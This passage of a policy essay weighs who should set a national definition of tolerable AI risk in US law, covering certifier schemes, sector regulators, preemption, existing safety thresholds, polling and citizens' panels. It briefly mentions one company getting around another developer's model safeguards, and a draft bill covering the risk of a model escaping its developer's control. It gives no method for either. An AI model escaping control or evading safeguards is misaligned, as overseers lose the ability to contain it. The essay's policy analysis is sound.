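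ARI's more thorough proposal would have developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of its revenue a certifier could earn from one developer, and rotate certifiers. The government would do all the examining at first. Later, each developer would have two examiners for each kind of risk, one that it chose and one from the government or assigned by it. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. By comparing the findings, the regulator could notice a lenient examiner without waiting for a disaster.

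Few certifiers are available to license today. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's blueprint for relying on a supply of certified assessors that will take years to build. Representative Josh Gottheimer, sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

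### Sector regulators

Existing regulators could also write the definition, because they already know how people use AI in their industries. Bank regulators understand wrongly refused loans, and the FDA understands wrong diagnoses, better than any central AI office would. The British government made this argument in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Instead of creating a new regulator, it asked existing ones to apply five common principles in their own fields.

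A year later, the same government conceded that highly capable general-purpose models pose a problem for this approach, because one model can be used in every sector and no single regulator is responsible for it. No sector regulator covers homemade nerve agents, for example. Sector regulators should write the definitions for harms that depend on a particular use, and a national definition is mainly for harms that could come from almost any copy of a model.

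### Floor or ceiling?

If Congress writes a national definition, it has to decide whether states can enforce stricter laws. Suppose federal law allows a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a state wants to allow only 1 in 100,000. The state can enforce its limit if the federal one is a floor, meaning a minimum level of protection, but not if it is a ceiling.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July was closer to a ceiling because, according to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published a summary, but not yet the text, of a revised version that would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, accepts that federal rules can displace state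 ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a ceiling. He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set its own floor.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. That is a more serious offer than overriding state laws with few federal rules to replace them, because states would give up their rules in exchange for a federal power that none of them has.

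A federal ceiling would keep the strictest large state from setting the limit for everyone, which would otherwise happen in practice because developers usually release one model for the whole country. Voters in Texas might reasonably object to living under a tolerance that Californians chose. But a ceiling would also apply any mistake in the federal definition to all fifty states and prevent any of them from correcting it. Since nobody can yet estimate these risks well, mistakes are likely, and a floor, which lets states set stricter limits, seems the safer choice for now.

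Even with a federal floor, it can be hard for courts to decide which law is more protective. If a state law covers attacks that kill 10 people but sets no probability limit, and the federal law covers attacks that kill 50 and sets a strict one, neither is clearly more protective. ARI would let compliance with a federal rule satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. That test is much easier to apply when both laws state their limits in the same units.

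Congress could also avoid most of this dispute by adopting a definition that binds only federal testers, which doesn't have to override any state law. The preemption dispute is about developers' legal duties, and agencies could share a definition while it continues.

### Existing safety thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to how AI developers have framed the problem. They argue that society already has risk thresholds for dangerous systems, which began with Cold War nuclear risk analyses. Defence and safety-critical systems have to meet these thresholds. In their account, AI companies and safety organisations have replaced the established methods with vaguer terms of their own, which Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism". Fear of an arms race and of speculative existential risks then helps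 to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail the older tests.

A new national definition could weaken scrutiny in sectors that already have stricter rules. Aircraft rules treat the loss of a single plane as catastrophic. If officials came to see AI risk as unacceptable only above 50 casualties, a developer might argue that an AI component in a small aircraft needed less scrutiny than a conventional component.

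The argument is convincing where AI is a component of a system that already has a threshold. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model on the open internet, because no nuclear or military standard specifies how much a chatbot may help a poisoner. Congress could address both points with a clause stating that the national definition never weakens an existing safety requirement. The hazard-scale proposal would similarly hold military AI to the standards for other weapons. It also warns that legal protections written for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail.

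### Everyday harms

A definition limited to catastrophes could draw attention and money away from preventing discrimination, fraud and harm to workers. People already suffer these harms, while an AI-assisted pandemic may never happen. Agencies might also assume that any harm the definition leaves out is acceptable.

There is some evidence against part of this worry. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which still worried them more. But the experiments studied individual readers, whereas an agency with a fixed budget has to choose what to test.

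The congressional agenda so far covers more than catastrophes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will pursue civil rights and workers' welfare alongside frontier safety, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) covers "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Including all of these in one risk definition would probably be a mistake. Discrimination is common enough to measure directly and is often illegal in a single case, so a yearly probability limit would add nothing. The definition need only state that leaving a harm out doesn't make it lawful.

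### A president who bends the definition

Another fear is that an administration would use a risk definition to reward friends and punish critics. The main evidence for this is the June export order against Anthropic. Sexton writes that the order came after another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and called officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI had a model with similar abilities and received no such order. Sexton doesn't claim to know the motive, but notes that Anthropic had already fallen out with the Department of War.

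Such suspicions are hard to disprove because the August testing framework is secret. Judges and journalists could compare decisions with a public definition, but it would protect developers much less if the president could rewrite it at will.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the state laws' minimum for casualties or damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

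A judge is a sensible safeguard against political abuse, but the bill also shows why companies shouldn't write the definition. Anthropic was the target of the June order and would benefit from a rule that makes such orders very hard to issue. ARI also relies on a court, but only after the order is issued. An emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force for a limited time while the court decided. Those first hours could matter a great deal if a model is already helping an attacker, and a developer hit by a malicious order would lose three days or somewhat more.

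### What pollsters have asked

Polls show that Americans want rules for AI, but they provide little evidence about who Americans think should set the limits. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The figure matches a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults from spring 2025. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules, and 80% chose the rules while 9% chose speed. Because the question combined two subjects, someone who cared only about data privacy would have given the same answer as someone afraid of biological weapons.

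Other surveys bear more directly on who should decide. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. But Americans were almost evenly split on whether they trusted their own country to regulate it effectively. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44% expressed at least some trust and 47% little or none.

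The November exit polls are even weaker evidence. Crowell & Moring cite one in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, though some of them were presumably thinking about electricity bills. None of these polls included a question about what chance of a disaster people would accept, or whether Congress, an agency or a panel of experts should set that level.

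### Four possible authors

| Author | Legitimacy | Expertise | Speed | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | High, since voters can remove members | Low without outside help | Slow and unpredictable | Mixed, with public votes but heavy lobbying |
| Expert agency | Borrowed from Congress | High if it can afford good staff | Months to years | Depends on its funding, appointments and hiring rules |
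| Security services | Low, because their reasons stay secret | High on attackers, lower on other risks | Fast | Hard for outsiders to judge |
| Citizens' panel | Fairly high if members are a random sample, but it can only advise | Low at first, so experts must brief it | Several months | High for members, lower for whoever selects the experts |

Congress has the best claim to make the value judgment, but it has a poor record of doing so. Senator John Hickenlooper complained of too little progress since Democrats formed an AI working group three years ago, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He wants a select committee on AI, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, says the idea "makes no sense". Incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House have also lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report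 cited by Lau and colleagues.

The votes would also be hard to find. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 senators and 259 representatives, Democrats would need 4 Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to pass it over President Trump's veto. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, so getting 4 Republican senators is plausible.

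An expert agency could write the technical parts much better. NIST is well suited to this because it consults widely. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in a recent workshop on AI incidents, and that NIST plans further guidance based on the results. But that guidance is voluntary, and a body used to consensus may struggle to impose a limit that the largest companies oppose. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and make developers suspend advanced work until the department had set safety requirements. A new department would have more power than NIST, but hiring would take time, and the only large pool of experienced recruits would be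 at the companies it regulates.

The security services know most about who might attack and how. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would use that knowledge to review models, while the Commerce Department would write the regulations. But the NSA also hacks foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, and the public could not tell whether this affected its judgment. It would be better suited to estimating threats than to deciding how much risk is tolerable.

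A citizens' panel is the least tested idea for AI, though other countries have used panels for difficult value judgments. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 members of the public and a judge, spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing evidence on abortion. It recommended a much more liberal law than most politicians had expected, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in 2018. A similar panel would have to rely on others' estimates of how likely a biological attack is, but it could recommend whether the country should tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and how much benefit to give up for the stricter limit.

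Most people find such small probabilities hard to judge, and their answers might change if an expert described the same risk as one expected attack in 10,000 years. The organisers could test for this by giving separate groups the same facts in different words. If the groups chose very different limits, Congress would know not to rely much on any exact figure. If they roughly agreed, Congress would have better evidence of what the public will tolerate than any existing poll.
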